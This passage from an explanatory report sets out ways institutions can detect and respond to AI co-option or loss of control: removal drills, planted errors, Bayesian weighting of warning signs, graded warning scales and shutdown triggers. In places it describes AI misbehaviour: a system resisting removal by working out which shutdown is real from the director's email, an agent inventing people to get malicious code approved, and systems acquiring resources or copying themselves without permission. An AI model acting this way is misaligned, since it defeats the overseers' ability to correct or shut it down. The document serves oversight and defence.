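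A warning sign is more useful if it rarely appears in healthy deployments. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a data backup, which is normal during office hours but suspicious at three in the morning if it goes to an outside server. The equivalent for co-option might be a low override rate on cases that managers already know the system got wrong. Managers can rarely count on having such cases, so they would have to create them.

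### Removal drills

In a removal drill, an institution switches its AI system off for a fixed time and measures how well people do the work. The benefits agency described earlier could do this for a day. Afterwards the system would need nearly five days to clear the 9,200 claims that the 40 caseworkers couldn't reach. The delay would harm claimants, though the agency could limit the harm by choosing claims that can wait. The director would learn how long her staff took to start and how many claims they got right. If they needed two hours to start one year and nine hours the next, she would know that the system was becoming harder to remove, even if the contract hadn't changed.

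Google has used a drill of this kind on ordinary software. Chubby, an internal service that helps the company's programs coordinate, failed so rarely that engineers began to build programs that couldn't work without it. Google therefore switched Chubby off on purpose in any quarter when it hadn't failed enough by itself. The outages exposed the new dependencies soon after engineers created them, when they were still easy to fix.

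Colonoscopies in Poland provide some evidence that using AI may weaken doctors' skills. After four medical centres introduced AI that spots growths, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in about 22% of patients, down from 28% before the centres adopted it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not account for the whole drop. Researchers could measure the drop only because doctors still performed some examinations without AI.

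A drill can also make an agency seem less dependent on AI than it is. When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in the spring of 2023, the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub roughly halved for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that get around such blocks rose at the same time. An agency whose staff quietly consult a chatbot on their phones during a drill will conclude that it can manage without AI. A one-day drill also can't show what happens in the third week, when people are tired and newspapers are reporting on the backlog.

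If the system had goals of its own, drills might also make it less likely to resist removal. A system that expects to be replaced has more reason to fight, but after 20 drills it would find it harder to tell the real removal from another exercise. This is speculative, and it wouldn't work if the system could find out which removal was real, for example by reading the director's email.

### Planted errors and records of who decided

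Planted errors test whether reviewers are checking the work. Airports use them because people overlook things they seldom see. Software inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and screeners learn afterwards whether they should have stopped the bag. In a laboratory imitation of baggage screening, volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. A caseworker who checks the drafts of a very accurate AI system also seldom sees errors, so may be more likely to miss them.

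If the agency's caseworkers check 1,600 drafts a day and 16 of those contain a planted error, the test takes up only 1% of their time. After 20 working days the agency has 320 results, enough to estimate the share of errors they catch to within about five percentage points. The agency also has to write convincing errors and make sure that the ones reviewers miss never reach a claimant. It is harder to test whether staff notice a missing option in a policy paper, but a director could remove a sensible option from a draft and see whether anyone asks for it.

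Besides a signature, a useful record of who decided would include which options the system offered, whether a person changed anything, and how long that person spent. If caseworkers took two minutes to write this down for each of 10,000 daily claims, they would need 333 hours a day, which is more than a full day's work for 40 people. Software could record the times instead, and the agency could ask caseworkers to explain only one decision in 50, which would take them less than seven hours a day in total.

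After Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud detection in 2013, the state could compare error rates with and without human involvement only because it had a record of which cases involved a person. It later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made with no human involvement, and 93% were wrong. Where a person had taken some part, the error rate was about 44%. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the 44% shows that many errors can remain even when a person is involved.

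With more invented figures, Bayes' rule shows how much these tests could add. Each row starts from a probability of 1%.

| Finding | Appears in problem cases | Appears in healthy cases | Probability of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low override rate | 90% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Staff fail a removal drill | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Reviewers miss most planted errors | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| Staff fail both tests, if the results are independent | 42% | 0.5% | 46% |
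| Unauthorised copies | 30% | 0.1% | 75% |

An agency that neglects its staff may fail both tests, so they probably wouldn't be independent, and 46% is too high. Even half that figure would justify a serious investigation, whereas a low override rate never would. A failed test also reveals a weakness worth fixing, even if the system has not taken over any decisions.

### Graded warning levels

Two research groups have proposed graded warning levels for AI, like those governments use for terrorism and pandemics. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) presents a scale from 0 to 5 designed for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The scale is adapted from a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It tracks seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent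 pursuit of the wrong goal, and a gradual loss of alignment.

| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | The behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two behaviours in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
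| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

Verma explained in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* that the levels should help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene before the risk grows. That requires people to agree on which level applies. In August 2026 the institute put the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents at Level 2. Yet it also found that the AISI agent that invented people to get malicious code approved had shown three of the seven behaviours in a single case, which the scale lists under Level 4. Level 4 may be too high, because the incidents weren't widespread and AISI knew of no harm from that case, but the published criteria don't make clear how many of them a case has to meet. If the same incident could count as Level 2 or Level 4, ministers can't yet use the scale to decide when to act.

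The scale has a larger gap for co-option, because all seven behaviours are things the AI system does. A defence ministry where nobody can plan a fuel delivery any more is still at Level 0 if its logistics software works as its makers intended. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over decisions. Their scale would fit that expectation better if it also included facts about the institution, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

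Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades outcomes instead of behaviour. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, drew 12 scenarios from 130 publications and compared how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm too small to count as a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Apollo sensibly wants laws and emergency plans to treat the three differently, but by the time an institution can tell which grade it has reached, it is already dealing with the damage.

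Apollo Research's idea of a "state of vulnerability" is more useful as a warning. Society enters this state when an advanced AI system has, or could get, so much ability and access that a single malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. People can give the system this access, or the system can take it by exploiting weaknesses, and Apollo expects the two to combine in practice. A ministry could therefore be vulnerable without having had a single incident, which the scale from 0 to 5 would miss. Apollo's summary doesn't include a way to measure when a ministry has reached this state, but a removal drill could provide one. For example, the ministry could decide in advance to count itself as vulnerable if its staff needed more than 48 hours to take over from the system.

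### Which sign should trigger which response?

Shutting a system down before investigating makes sense when the expected harm from leaving it running exceeds the cost of stopping it. Suppose a ministry finds an unauthorised copy of its logistics system. Disconnecting the system for a day would cost £1 million, and a hostile system left connected for that day would do £20 million of damage. If there is a 75% chance that the system is hostile, the expected damage is £15 million, so the ministry should disconnect it first and investigate afterwards. The same is true at any probability above 5%.

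A low override rate calls for a different decision. The probability of a problem is 1.5%, and removing the system for good would cost perhaps £50 million. If the system had taken over the ministry's decisions, another month might do £2 million of harm, so the expected cost of waiting a month is £30,000. The ministry would do better to spend that month running drills and planting errors.

| Sign | First response | Should the ministry shut the system down? |
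|---|---|---|
| Contract widens or spending drifts | Audit all the changes together and grant no new permissions until the audit ends | No |
| Overrides fall | Plant errors | No |
| Reviewers miss most planted errors | Slow the work down, add reviewers and narrow the system's permissions | Not unless the real errors are dangerous |
| Staff fail a removal drill | Rebuild a way of working without the system, then repeat the drill | Not yet, since they couldn't cope |
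| Unexplained computing use or funds | Save the logs and block new spending | Yes, if nobody can explain it within hours |
| Unauthorised copies or access | Cut off the network and change passwords, then warn others who use the same model | Yes, at once |

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes, which helps to explain why shutdown suits confrontation better than co-option. People usually picture an AI catastrophe as decisive, a single overwhelming event such as an attack by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, could also accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. Her subject is the fate of humanity, but the same distinction applies to a single ministry.

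A decisive danger gives people a moment to act and a particular system to stop. When a danger is accumulative, no single month is bad enough to justify an emergency, and by the time the combined harm is bad enough, the system may be doing work that nobody else can do. Switching it off won't bring back the planners who retired, so the remedy has to be gradual too, with people hired and trained while the system keeps running. Setting triggers in advance also helps, because a director who has promised to freeze new permissions after a failed drill doesn't have to persuade anyone that this month is worse than last month.

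Shutdown also has limits against confrontation. If copies are running elsewhere, switching off the known one may do little except warn the others, and security teams sometimes watch an intruder to find all its ways in before they expel it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that preparing for the second kind means restricting in advance what an AI system could attack. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise treats a system that actively resists correction as much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

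The hardest case combines the two routes. Bollinger and colleagues describe a trusted system that starts to acquire outside computing power or money without permission. Outsiders could finally see traces of its activity, but the ministry would have to shut the system down immediately, when it would be least able to cope without it. The Pentagon took seven to eight months to stop using a model that did not resist. A ministry that has practised working without its system for a day can at least switch it off immediately and spend that day looking for copies of it.
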